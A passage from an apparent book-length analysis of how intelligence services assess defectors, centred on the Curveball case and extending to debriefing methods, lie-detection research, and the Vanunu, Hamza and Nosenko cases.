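American warnings grew stronger although al-Janabi provided nothing new after September 2001. In December 2000 an American intelligence report said that credible reporting from a single source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that this was unconfirmed. By October 2001 WINPAC judged that Iraq was still making at least three agents. A year later the agencies' joint estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed its information about the mobile plants to several sources. Analysts had calculated the maximum output of seven trucks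 running nonstop for six months, though al-Janabi claimed to have seen only one. His account also influenced judgments about Iraq's chemical weapons, which he had not discussed. One analyst, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, said that much of the confidence about those weapons was based on the confidence about biological ones.

### The warnings and how analysts dismissed them

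The doctor who took al-Janabi's blood in May 2000 was on loan from the Defense Department to the CIA, and the BND introduced him as a German. The test was inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that al-Janabi had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English. WINPAC analysts heard that al-Janabi might be an alcoholic and kept using his reports. The hangover was poor evidence of lying, but al-Janabi's English mattered more because it meant that the BND had given the Americans a false reason for keeping them away from him. The doctor put his doubts in an email on 4 February 2003, the day before Powell's speech. His supervisor replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and later told Senate investigators that this was only a personal opinion.

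Early in 2001 the CIA learned that the BND considered al-Janabi "out of control" and could not find him. CIA operations officers told WINPAC but not analysts at other agencies, who kept reading his reports unaware of the problem.

Satellite photographs contradicted al-Janabi's story. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that a wall at Djerf al-Naddaf stood across the route he said the trucks used. WINPAC's analysts set this aside because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his account. They also speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. They had some grounds, since information from 1998 indicated that the Iraqis had broken and rebuilt part of the wall. But Iraq would have needed a decoy wall only if it was hiding something at the site, which was the point in dispute. Under this reasoning the blocked route did not count against al-Janabi, even though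 an open one would have supported him.

In April 2002 another foreign service that received his reports (Britain's MI6, according to the Los Angeles Times) told the CIA it was not convinced he was wholly reliable. It had found inconsistencies in his account and thought some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. But it also said it was inclined to believe much of what he reported because of the technical detail, and it continued to back him officially. WINPAC's analysts remained confident in him, citing the same detail, the feasibility of the design, some documents and a report from another source.

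On 19 December 2002 an executive assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to settle the agency's internal dispute over how far to trust al-Janabi's reports. Margaret Henoch, who headed the operations group responsible for Germany, said that nobody had vetted him adequately and that the agency should not rely on him. His reports had improved markedly, then declined once he had the right to stay in Germany. The evidence that supposedly confirmed them showed only that he had been to certain places. A WINPAC analyst replied that the reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. According to a participant quoted in the Los Angeles Times, the analyst said that she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and Henoch retorted that he had got them there too.

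The analyst won the argument. The executive assistant regarded her as the expert on the case, and he played down Henoch's objections in the memo he drafted the next day. But he also recognised how much depended on al-Janabi, since without him the CIA had one other human source on the subject and little else.

On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Berlin sent a last warning that the BND had not been able to verify the reports and that the source himself was "problematical". The station advised headquarters to think very seriously before using unverifiable information on such an important subject. McLaughlin remembered asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball in January or February and receiving strong assurances. On 3 February McLaughlin's assistant wrote to the operations division to ask where al-Janabi was and how Germany might react in the days after the speech. The assistant mentioned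 the risk that al-Janabi or the press might reveal that his credibility was doubtful, but did not ask whether his story was true.

The commission blamed the analysts' resistance on their settled belief that Iraq had such weapons, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements. It was not authorized to investigate how politicians used those judgements. It thought the CIA's leaders should have pushed much harder to meet al-Janabi, even if this damaged relations with the Germans.

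### Detail, feasibility and the supposed replica

The memo of 20 December 2002 gave five reasons for believing al-Janabi. His reports were detailed and technical. Other intelligence had confirmed the existence and layout of facilities he described. UNSCOM had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation". American contractors had replicated his design. A second émigré had said that Iraqis loaded munitions with biological agent from a mobile facility.

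The first two were weak. Al-Janabi was an engineer who had worked in the Baghdad office where he said the program began, so he could describe buildings, equipment and colleagues accurately without ever having seen a germ truck. The documents showed that Iraqis had once considered the idea. *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* (Leitenberg, 2006) and a later instalment with the same title examined where American ideas about the trucks had come from. In the later instalment, Leitenberg notes that an Iraqi general told UNSCOM in 1996 that he had suggested mobile production before 1990. UNSCOM's senior biological inspectors still thought such vehicles unlikely. As for the munitions, satellites could not find the mobile facility at the reported place near Baghdad, and analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it.

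Gaps in al-Janabi's knowledge also counted in his favour. A BND analyst told the Los Angeles Times that it would have been easier to assume he was lying if he had claimed expertise in germ weapons or access to other secret programs. That is fair, because people who invent stories often claim too much. But analysts were treating both his precision and his vagueness as signs of honesty, so it is hard to see what answers would have made them suspicious.

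The memo's strongest-sounding evidence was its statement that contractors had confirmed and replicated the design, to which it added in brackets "it works". McLaughlin later said only that an independent laboratory had assessed the processes as workable engineering designs. Leitenberg concluded that even this was probably an overstatement and that no replica had existed. Graphic artists at Battelle, a research contractor, had drawn three vehicles fitted with the equipment that the CIA and Battelle thought such a plant would need. Nobody seems to have built a mock-up or grown even a harmless substitute for a germ agent. If this is right, Battelle did not test al-Janabi's design, because the drawings reflected what the CIA already supposed. The Los Angeles Times reported instead that CIA artists had worked from al-Janabi's rough sketches.

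Another contractor did begin building a truck mock-up in Frederick, Maryland, in September 2001. Leitenberg thinks it was almost certainly for training American special forces, who might have to capture such vehicles. He does not rule out that CIA officials found it reassuring.

A working replica would have shown only that somebody could build a germ plant on a truck. This would have been weak support for the story, since a chemical engineer inventing it would naturally describe a machine that could work. The design was still worth checking, because finding it impossible would have discredited the story.

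### Powell's speech of 5 February 2003

Powell spent several days at CIA headquarters removing doubtful claims from his speech. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had pressed particularly hard on the mobile laboratories and that the CIA "stood by it adamantly". Lawrence Wilkerson, then his chief of staff, recalled in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Germans say U.S. used bad Iraq data* that the agency's leaders considered the laboratories the most solid evidence Powell had.

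In the speech Powell described an eyewitness who had been at the site when 12 technicians died. According to Wendler (2004), in *Powell's Unsound German Sources*, he said that Iraq had put such factories on 18 trucks. He showed drawings of the vehicles, as there were no photographs. He cited four human sources, and each later proved to have a serious defect:

| How Powell described the source | What was wrong |
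|---|---|
| A chemical engineer who was present during production | This was al-Janabi, who had invented the story. |
| A civil engineer in a position to know the details | He had provided one report, in June 2001, and contradicted it in October 2003. |
| A source in a position to know, who described plants on trucks and railway cars | He had also provided one report. The CIA later discovered that he was not the direct source of the information. |
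| An Iraqi major who had defected | The DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody told Powell. |

BND officials watched Powell's speech with alarm. The officer who supervised al-Janabi's case told the Los Angeles Times that the service had always said the information was unproven, and that he had assumed the Americans had much more evidence from satellites and special forces. Iraqi officials, terrified that Powell might be right, searched the country for the trailers, according to a former CIA official who helped interrogate Iraqis after the war.

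Three or four days after the speech, UN inspectors visited Djerf al-Naddaf. One of them, the microbiologist Rocco Casagrande, got into the locked warehouse and took samples from the floor and walls. They tested negative for germ agents, but this was weak evidence because more than four years had passed since the supposed accident. The inspectors also saw that the wall was solid and permanent and that the building lacked the doors al-Janabi had described, so trucks could not have used it as he said. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council that searches had found no evidence of mobile plants.

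### How the story fell apart

In April and May 2003, coalition troops found two trailers carrying suspicious-looking equipment. Officials showed photographs of them to al-Janabi, who recognised parts like the ones he had described. The CIA and the DIA soon announced that the trailers were biological weapons plants, but the Iraq Survey Group eventually concluded that they had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. Al-Janabi's identification could not have settled the question, because he had made up his account of the trucks and was unlikely to deny that the trailers resembled it.

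That summer analysts went to Iraq to investigate al-Janabi. Their leader, a WINPAC analyst whom the Los Angeles Times calls "Jerry", had championed al-Janabi's case. The people al-Janabi had named as members of the program consistently said they knew nothing about it, and its supposed designers had never heard of him. His former supervisors said the office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed to have started work on the trucks. According to his personnel file, he was a trainee engineer who had finished last in his class, though he had claimed to be first.

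Travel records, which were harder to dispute, matched his family's recollections and showed that he was abroad from July to December 1998, so he could not have been at the accident. The firing also helps explain his mistake about the wall, which was visible in satellite images from May 1997, two years after he lost his job.

By the end of October 2003, Jerry and a colleague had reported that al-Janabi's information was "all false". Jerry's office director accused him of bias and of causing trouble, and WINPAC later asked him to leave. Other analysts still believed al-Janabi, and managers were reluctant to disown him while they hoped to question him directly. In January 2004, the travel records persuaded most of the analysts who still believed him that his account was false.

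The BND let the CIA interview al-Janabi only after George Tenet, the CIA director, intervened. According to *Case Study*, several senior BND officers threatened to resign if the CIA got access. In March 2004 a German-speaking CIA officer interviewed al-Janabi at length, showed him satellite images and went through the contradictions one by one. He could not explain the wall. He suggested that the officer was mistaken or that a photograph was doctored, and eventually stopped answering, but he never confessed. In May the CIA withdrew the reports, noting that he had lost his claimed access in 1995 and "appears to be fabricating".

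### Al-Janabi's explanations and the exile group

In 2005 a BND analyst said that al-Janabi still believed his own story. The Independent's *Out of hiding* reported that he later denied ever making the claims when the BBC secretly filmed him. In 2011 he admitted that he had lied. The Local quotes him as saying he had told "a false story about mobile bioweapons labs" to increase the pressure on Saddam Hussein. He said he had not wanted a war and had thought he was talking to a weapons inspector, not the BND.

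Al-Janabi's confession confirms what investigators had already established, but it is less reliable about his motives. CIA officials believed that he mainly wanted asylum, which fits the timing of his cooperation better than the reasons he gave. He may also have based his story on a real project. The Iraq Survey Group found that the seed project he had called a cover was a genuine agricultural scheme that Kamel had ordered in 1994. According to records found in Baghdad, officials considered mounting the seed equipment on trucks in 1995 but installed it in warehouses instead. Al-Janabi may have heard about these plans at work and falsely described the trucks as germ plants.

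Many people suspected that the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi that campaigned for Saddam's overthrow, had coached Curveball. The major in Powell's speech had come through the group, and Curveball said his brother had been one of Chalabi's bodyguards. Leitenberg described how the idea of mobile laboratories might have reached him. The UN inspector Scott Ritter said he had told Chalabi in 1998 that he suspected Iraq had mobile laboratories, and was later struck by how closely Curveball's reports matched his speculation.

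The commission found no evidence for this. It reported that the CIA's postwar investigations had concluded that the group did not influence, control or have any connection with al-Janabi's reporting. BND officials said that he had little contact with his brother. A simpler explanation for the resemblance that Ritter noticed is that inspectors and Iraqi officials were already familiar with the idea of mobile laboratories. Leitenberg presented the link to Chalabi only as a possibility.

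### Whether the CIA's leaders were told

Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, said he had warned his superiors repeatedly. In September or October 2002, over lunch in Washington, he asked a BND representative for access to al-Janabi. By Drumheller's account, the German said that al-Janabi was crazy, had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this publicly to avoid embarrassment. Drumheller passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal" because he did not realise how much depended on this one source. When he saw a draft of Powell's speech, he said, he cut the Curveball material and told McLaughlin about the problem in person. McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." Drumheller also said he had raised it with Tenet by telephone the night before the speech, and that Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted.

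McLaughlin and Tenet denied this. In a statement on the Federation of American Scientists website, McLaughlin said he had no memory of the meeting, it was not in his calendar, and he would never have let Powell use the material if he had known. He asked why nobody had written up the German's remark as a formal warning, which would have forced the agency to act. He said nobody had objected later either, when the CIA used the reports for briefings or for its paper on the trailers. Tenet agreed he had phoned Drumheller that evening, but said he had only wanted a phone number.

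Henoch and James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, both remembered Drumheller telling them about his talk with McLaughlin. This shows that he told the story early, but they were repeating what he had said. Another officer, whose support was more independent, recalled Drumheller raising the problem before the speech. He also remembered emailing one of McLaughlin's aides about it, though the aide did not remember receiving the email.

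The surviving emails are milder than the conversations people remember. On 19 December Henoch wrote that al-Janabi had perhaps been "embellishing, a bit". Before the speech, her division wrote to McLaughlin's assistant that the BND could not vouch for the information and was worried that al-Janabi might not have had direct access, but it did not call him a fabricator. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard the full case. It found no evidence that the doubts had reached Powell. It also observed that the criticism became less pointed when officers wrote it down and as it rose through the ranks. Officers could have felt that they had given a clear warning, while their superiors remembered only a passing complaint about a difficult source.

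### How clearly German intelligence warned

August Hanning, who headed the BND at the time, told a German newspaper that the Americans had presented unconfirmed reports as fact and that he had written to Tenet about his concerns. According to The Local, he also said the Americans had assured him they would not use the information in Powell's speech. The letter reached CIA headquarters with a cable from Berlin on 20 December 2002. Tenet wrote in his memoirs that he never saw the letter and had heard only that the Germans had cleared the material for use.

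On the same day, the BND refused the CIA access to al-Janabi but agreed to let the agency use his information publicly if it protected him as the source. In 2001 the BND had also hosted a meeting at which several intelligence services judged the core of his reporting reliable. McLaughlin reasonably took the permission as a sign of confidence. BND officials said that the Americans had repeatedly assured them that three or four other sources supported the story. Each side could therefore believe that the other had better grounds for trusting al-Janabi's account than it did.

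The BND's official warning was that it could not verify the reports. This was accurate and should have kept them out of the speech, but it is much weaker than saying that the source was probably lying. The main evidence for the stronger warning is Drumheller's account of the lunch. Tenet wrote that the German officer, asked about it years later, denied calling al-Janabi a fabricator and said he had warned only that al-Janabi was a single source whom nobody could verify. If the officer did say that the BND would deny its doubts, his later denial neither disproves nor confirms Drumheller's version.

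Germany's parliament did not examine the matter closely. In 2008 Stadler told DW's *Curveball Affair* that the parliamentary committee supervising the intelligence services would hear a government report but question no witnesses. The BND never admitted that its source was not credible and, according to Kundnani, continued to pay him until 2008.

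## Questioning the source: what they could know and whether they are truthful

Al-Janabi's German questioners learned much about the supposed trucks but too little about his own movements, which later showed that he had lied. Careful debriefers establish what a source could have known before asking about the secret itself.

### The order of a debriefing

Questioners start with the source's identity and employment because outsiders can often check these without knowing anything about the weapons. They ask for papers, pay records, the names of classmates and supervisors, and the reason the job ended. They then ask which buildings the source worked in, on which dates and shifts, which doors the source's pass opened, and when the source was away for illness, training or travel. Asking this early makes a source who is inventing a story commit to dates before learning which ones matter.

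Next, the source tells the whole story without interruption. This account is valuable because the questioners have not yet revealed what they know or hope to hear. They should record it in the source's own language, since a summary or translation may leave out hesitations that later prove important.

The most useful specific question is "How do you know?" Schum (2005), in *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*, distinguishes three possible answers: the source saw the event, heard about it from someone else, or inferred it from other facts. If the source heard about it, the questioner has to assess everyone along the chain. Tucker, in *From Unreliable Sources*, calculates that if one person passes on information with a reliability of 0.5 and a second repeats it with a reliability of 0.9, the result has a reliability of only 0.45. If the source inferred it, the questioner should record the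 observations separately from the conclusion, because the observations may be sound even if the reasoning is poor.

Questioners also mix in questions whose answers they already know, which the US Army's 2006 manual on human intelligence calls control questions. They can also show the source a document they know is false, such as the forged letter that Kamel rejected, or ask about something outside the source's access, where the honest answer is "I don't know". Vouching for a forgery is a clear warning sign, but a source who passes these tests may still be lying about the main point, particularly if a hostile service has prepared them.

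Questioners return to the same points days or weeks later, in different words and a different order. Honest people forget and correct themselves, so small changes mean little, but a change in where the source was standing or who gave the order needs an explanation. Questioners should decide beforehand which changes would count against the source. Otherwise they can treat a story that changes as a sign of lying and one that stays the same as a sign of rehearsal, and no answer could help an honest source.

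### How leading questions plant answers

The wording of a question can alter what people believe they saw. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. A week later they asked the students whether there had been any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" remembered some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit".

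A defector is under more pressure than a student watching a film. Someone who needs asylum may agree with a suggestion to please the questioner, and an interpreter may turn a doubtful answer into a firm one. A source who is asked whether the tanks were for anthrax also learns that the questioner suspects anthrax, and may bring it up unprompted at the next session. Anyone who reads only the later transcript will think the source raised it first.

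An open question, such as "What was in the tanks?", avoids suggesting an answer. When a questioner does have to suggest one, the record should show it. UNSCOM's note-taker did this once in the Kamel interview, adding in brackets that Kamel had accepted a prompt about the name of a site, but did not mark his "yes" to a suggested 25 warheads. Answers that contradict a suggestion deserve more attention. Kamel had said that certain centrifuges used only 20 kilowatts of power, and when Zifferero told him he meant megawatts, he insisted on kilowatts. This shows that he was not simply agreeing, though it doesn't prove him right.

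### Competence and credibility

David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, spent decades studying how far to believe witnesses. In 2007 he and Jon Morris applied this work to human sources of intelligence. They distinguished competence, which is whether a source could have known something, from credibility, which is whether to believe what the source reports.

In his 2005 essay Schum divides competence into access and understanding. He derives credibility from an old philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A witness knows that something happened if it did happen, the witness had good evidence of it, and the witness believed that evidence. The listener has only the testimony and must work backwards through these steps. Each step raises a different doubt, and a questioner can check each in a different way:

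| Attribute | What to ask | How a questioner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Was the source in a position to observe the event? | Compare the map of places and dates with personnel and travel records. |
| Understanding | Did the source understand what they observed? | Have a specialist ask how the process works and find where the source's knowledge stops. |
| Veracity | Does the source believe what they are reporting? | Use known answers, false documents and repeated questions. |
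| Objectivity | Did the belief come from the evidence, or from what the source expected or wanted? | Ask for the bare observations before the conclusion. |
| Observational sensitivity | How good were the source's senses and the conditions? | Ask about distance, light, time and state of health. |

Schum complained that intelligence documents he had read gave a source's good access as the reason to believe him. *Assessing the Believability of Evidence* (2016), a chapter from a textbook he co-wrote, calls this a basic error, since access and truthfulness don't imply each other. Access can even help a source lie, as al-Janabi's knowledge of his old office made his lies more convincing.

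Tucker objects that a source need not understand or even believe a message to pass it on. A double agent might give a colleague true information to deliver to the enemy but tell him it is false. This is a fair criticism of the scheme as a general theory of testimony. A clerk in a weapons program who copies figures from a dial can provide good evidence without understanding it, but investigators should not then rely on the clerk's explanation of what the figures mean.

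Schum also concedes that people's beliefs about an event can change before they describe it. A person who was unsure at first may become certain after years of thinking about it or several rounds of questioning. Notes made at the time are therefore better evidence than confident recollection.

### Mordechai Vanunu: a technician tested by physicists

Mordechai Vanunu worked for nine years at Israel's secret nuclear centre at Dimona. In 1986 he told the Sunday Times that its underground plant was extracting plutonium for bombs. The newspaper had been fooled by the forged Hitler Diaries three years earlier and was anxious not to repeat the mistake. According to Press Gazette, its reporter Peter Hounam debriefed Vanunu for 12 days in Australia before flying him to London, where the checking continued for some weeks.

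The newspaper invited Frank Barnaby, a nuclear physicist who had worked at Britain's weapons laboratory, to look for scientific flaws in the story. *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986) quotes him calling the testimony "totally convincing". Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, studied the transcript and photographs and agreed. Vanunu had secretly taken about sixty pictures, including some of a control room and of mock-up bomb components. Israel confirmed that he had worked at Dimona, and its later indictment dated his employment there from November 1976 to October 1985. The Los Angeles Times article *Europe Peace Group Voices 'Profound Shock' at Vanunu Spy Conviction* reported that the indictment also accused him of taking out films and notes on the centre's "top-secret wings".

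His access was therefore about as well established as a defector's can be. His figures still needed care. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel’s Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, checked them with computer models of the reactor and found that they led to two different totals. Vanunu had described the liquid flowing through one unit of the plant, and also the "buttons" of plutonium metal that workers made each week during the 242 days a year that the plant ran:

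- **From the liquid:** 0.175 grams per litre × 20.9 litres an hour × 24 hours × 242 days ≈ 21 kilograms a year.
- **From the buttons:** 9 buttons a week × 130 grams × 34.6 weeks ≈ 40 kilograms a year.

The Sunday Times printed the higher figure, 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, and calculated that it was enough for ten bombs a year. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think the lower figure is right, because making 40 kilograms would have needed more uranium and power than the reactor could practically handle. They suggest that some of the buttons contained old plutonium, which Israel was recycling into new weapon designs. Vanunu may have counted the buttons correctly without knowing this. If so, he was truthful and observant but misunderstood what his count meant, and Barnaby and the newspaper did not catch the error.

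The same calculations support Vanunu's honesty. His figures for the liquid and his statement that fuel stayed in the reactor for three months imply a core of about 17 tonnes of uranium, twice what American visitors' data from 1961 would suggest. But he also said that the fuel rods were two inches (about 5 centimetres) thick, compared with the 3.56 centimetres recorded in 1961, and rods of that size would roughly double the uranium. Someone making up the story would have had to work out a good deal of reactor engineering to make these details agree. The match is not conclusive, because the model also assumes improvements to the cooling system that satellite pictures neither confirm nor rule out.

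Vanunu also claimed that Dimona was enriching uranium with lasers and centrifuges, in areas he could not enter. Israel had the expertise, but no public evidence confirms that it ran a production plant there. In a 2004 statement publicised by the Federation of American Scientists, Barnaby judged that Vanunu knew only what a technician would be expected to know. This was useful to his questioners because it showed where they should stop treating him as an authority.

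### Sai Thein Win: real photographs, doubtful inference

Sai Thein Win, a Burmese army major and engineer trained partly in Russia, left Burma in 2010 with documents and photographs from military workshops. He gave them to the Democratic Voice of Burma, an exile broadcaster, and said the army was trying to build nuclear weapons. Robert Kelley, an American engineer and former IAEA inspector, examined the material for the broadcaster. He found the source believable and concluded that the equipment made sense only as part of a weapons program, though a crude one far from success.

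Much of the argument concerned a steel vessel known as a bomb reactor. The name refers to a sealed container that can withstand a violent chemical reaction, not to explosives. Such a vessel can be used to turn a uranium compound into metal, which is a step towards a weapon, but it can also be used to produce other metals. In 2011 David Albright and Christina Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, argued that the Burmese equipment could well have had a non-nuclear purpose, such as making rare-earth metals.

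The photographs established that the major had been inside the workshops and that the objects existed, but not what the objects were for. An engineer who makes a part knows its dimensions and the quality of the work first-hand, but may know its purpose only from what superiors have told him. Kelley, despite his expertise, was also inferring the purpose from pictures. Better evidence would have come from someone who had loaded the vessel, from purchase records for the chemicals, or from a sample of the residue. Without these, a fair reading is that Sai Thein Win honestly reported suspicious equipment and that the nuclear program remained unproven.

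### Khidhir Hamza: a real job and an inflated role

Khidhir Hamza, the nuclear scientist whom Kamel called a professional liar, left Iraq in 1994 and later settled in the United States. His 2000 memoir, *Saddam's Bombmaker*, presented him as a leading figure in the effort to build an Iraqi bomb. Imad Khadduri, who also worked in the nuclear program, described Hamza's role as much smaller.

Kamel was a hostile witness with reasons to look down on Hamza, a subordinate who had fled, so his insult alone proves little. More usefully, he told UNSCOM that Hamza "worked with us" in a design centre opposite a Baghdad hotel and had consulted him, but had been "always looking for promotions" and had delivered nothing. Kamel could have denied knowing Hamza if he had wanted to discredit him completely, but he confirmed that Hamza had been employed there and had some access, while disputing his importance.

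The date a defector's access ended mattered even more than his rank. In the summer of 2002, Hamza told a US Senate committee that Iraq could have enough uranium for three bombs by 2005. He had left Iraq eight years earlier, so he could not have based this on anything he had seen in the program. The Iraq Survey Group later found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons work after 1991. An audience that heard him called "Saddam's bombmaker" had little reason to notice that he was giving an opinion about events after his departure. Stating when his access ended would have made this clear.

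### How well people detect lies

People without special training or equipment do only slightly better than chance when judging whether a stranger is lying, though many questioners trust their ability to read a face or a voice. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 such people made this judgement. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given them 50. They recognised 61 per cent of the true statements but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

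Watching people hardly helped judges detect lies. Those who saw silent video were right about half the time, and those who only listened did slightly better. Judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who could both see and hear the speaker. Experts did no better than lay people. Seeing al-Janabi's expression would therefore have helped the CIA little. When the agency could not meet him, it lost much more because it could not choose the questions.

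Bond and DePaulo also found that people who badly want to be believed tend to look deceptive. A defector's safety may depend on being believed, so an honest but frightened engineer may seem less credible than a relaxed liar.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examined whether these poor results arise because judges look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. The evidence favoured the second explanation. People mostly use cues that have some connection with lying, but the connection is too weak to be much use. Training questioners to watch for different gestures is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

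Almost all these experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. Real defectors may not divide so evenly. If ten of a hundred defectors are lying and a questioner performs at the average rates, the questioner will suspect about five of the ten liars and 35 of the 90 honest people. About seven of every eight suspects will be innocent. This is a reason to distrust demeanour, but it does not justify giving up on questioning, because the studies did not test long debriefings in which questioners could check facts between sessions.

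### Polygraphs

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions. In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed 57 studies of polygraph accuracy, most of them laboratory tests about a specific event such as a staged theft. The committee concluded that such tests could be used to distinguish liars from truthful people at rates well above chance but well below perfection when the subjects had not learned to defeat them.

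The committee considered screening 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a test more accurate than the committee thought likely. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 loyal employees failed, they would miss eight of the spies.

A polygraph is more useful when a service questions one defector about one event, because the questions can be precise. But it can at most indicate whether the defector is lying, so it cannot catch an honest mistake. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists polygraphs among possible ways to enforce limits on AI research and argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. This is reasonable if a failed test leads investigators to check more facts, but it doesn't justify less scrutiny when someone passes.

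### Structured interviews and AI

Changing the questions has produced better results. In 2006 Maria Hartwig and colleagues had 82 police trainees each interview a mock suspect. Half the suspects had stolen a wallet, and the trainees knew of evidence against them, such as fingerprints. Half the trainees had learned to take a free account first and then ask questions that touched on the evidence without revealing it. These trainees judged 85 per cent of cases correctly, against 56 per cent for the untrained half. Guilty suspects who did not know about the fingerprints tended to deny having been near the wallet. These results support putting the free account and known-answer questions early in a debriefing, but the technique works only when the questioner already has some reliable facts.

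Other interviewers make lying harder, for example by asking for the story in reverse order. Aldert Vrij and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind in 2017 and reported 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary interviews. Timothy Levine and colleagues replied that small and unreliable samples had inflated the difference, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. These techniques are untested on people with months to prepare and a government helping them.

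Riccardo Loconte and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to detect lies, using true and false statements about people's opinions, memories and plans. It classified about 79 per cent of new statements of the same kinds correctly, but did little better than chance on a kind it had not trained on. This is a problem for assessing defectors, because no one has a large collection of verified true and false defector statements to train a model on.

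Markowitz and Levine (2025) tested whether AI models could tell if people were lying. In one set of interrogation-style interviews, the models identified 86 per cent of the lies but only 20 per cent of the truths. They judged most people to be lying, so their overall accuracy was close to chance. Newer models may do better. AI is probably more useful for comparing hundreds of pages of testimony and finding places where a source changed a date or claimed to be in two cities at once. Investigators can check such contradictions themselves, which they can't do with an honesty score.

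### Yuri Nosenko and the cost of suspicion

The CIA was divided over whether to trust Nosenko, a KGB officer who first approached the agency in Geneva in 1962 and defected early in 1964, about ten weeks after President Kennedy's assassination. He said he had handled the KGB's file on Kennedy's assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never used Oswald. The timing was suspiciously convenient for Moscow. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had also warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him, and Nosenko had lied about his rank.

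These were good reasons to question him carefully, but the CIA instead locked him up in April 1964 and tried to make him confess. Before his first polygraph test, officers decided that the examiner would tell him he had failed, whatever the result. They kept him in solitary confinement, first in an attic and later in a windowless concrete cell built for the purpose. John Hart, a CIA officer who reviewed the case, told Congress in 1978 that the agency had held him for 1,277 days and questioned him on only 292 of them.

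Nosenko never confessed. He had given the Americans real information, including the location of microphones in their Moscow embassy, but his doubters could explain this as information the KGB had been willing to give up to make him credible. Hart found that some of Nosenko's supposed contradictions came from poor translation and faulty records of the 1962 meetings. The interrogators could have checked both without imprisoning him. Another internal review cleared him in 1968, and the CIA later compensated him and employed him as a consultant.

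The agency had lost years in which it could have questioned Nosenko as a cooperative witness about the KGB, and it had treated him with great cruelty after he came to it for help. That treatment also damaged the evidence the agency wanted, because isolation and fear can make an honest man change his story as easily as a liar. In 1979 the congressional committee investigating Kennedy's death concluded that Nosenko had lied about Oswald, but his answers from captivity could not show why.

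## Motive and reward

Nosenko's account of Oswald suited Moscow, and the CIA officers who doubted him took this as a sign that he was lying. But a convenient story may still be true. Most insiders who reveal a secret program want something, such as a visa, money or the downfall of a former boss. An investigator who dismissed them all would have few sources left, and those selfless sources could still be wrong.

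### What the source gains from the claim

A source's motive is less useful for judging a claim than what they gain from it and whether they would still gain if it were false. Suppose an engineer seeking asylum says that a certain plant makes germ weapons. If officials grant asylum to anyone with an interesting story, a false claim helps him as much as a true one, so his claim is weak evidence. If he gets nothing until inspectors find the equipment he described, he has good reason to be accurate, even though his motive is the same.

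A source's beliefs about rewards matter more than the actual rules. A refugee who has heard that weapons stories lead to residence permits may invent such a story even if the authorities never reward unchecked information. Questioners should therefore find out early what the source has heard about rewards, and from whom.

Whistleblower law mostly ignores motive. According to Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, the European Union's 2019 directive protects people who believe in good faith that the misconduct they report occurred, whatever their reasons for reporting it. The main American reward laws also disregard motive. This makes sense when deciding whom to protect or pay, but motive can help an investigator decide what to believe, because different motives tend to distort an account in different ways.

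### The patterns motives leave

Sources who want asylum or money have a reason to say more while the decision is pending. They may add claims when investigators lose interest and offer little more once they get the permit or payment, as Curveball did after he won the right to stay in Germany. An honest source may show the same pattern, talking more freely as trust grows and then running out of things to say. Investigators can compare the dates of new claims with the dates of promises and payments, and look at what the source added. A technician who remembers another colleague in the same laboratory is less worrying than one who recalls a second secret site just before the payments end.

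Defectors who want revenge usually have a particular target. A dismissed scientist may describe a laboratory accurately but blame everything on the director who dismissed her, so investigators should check the director's role separately. A grudge can also support a defector's claim. If the scientist complained about the work before losing her job, she may have been dismissed for objecting, and her employer's records may confirm the order of events.

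Exiles who want a foreign government to overthrow their own have political reasons to describe a present danger rather than an old one, and to do so while the foreign government is deciding whether to act. They may know the past well, so investigators should check their claims about the present most carefully.

People who act from conscience often complain internally first and may give up a great deal by speaking. Vanunu, for example, spent 18 years in prison. Such sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but someone convinced that an employer is doing wrong may mistake equipment with an innocent use for part of a weapon, or exaggerate to make others act.

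Sources who fear blame tend to be precise about other people and vague about themselves. Kamel's poor memory of the VX work he had overseen fits this pattern. Promising not to prosecute may persuade a source to disclose what they left out, but it can also encourage them to accuse someone more important to earn the promise.

Sources who want fame tend to exaggerate their own role, as Hamza apparently did in his memoir. The earliest record of what such a source claimed is usually the most reliable.

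### Thirty whistleblower cases

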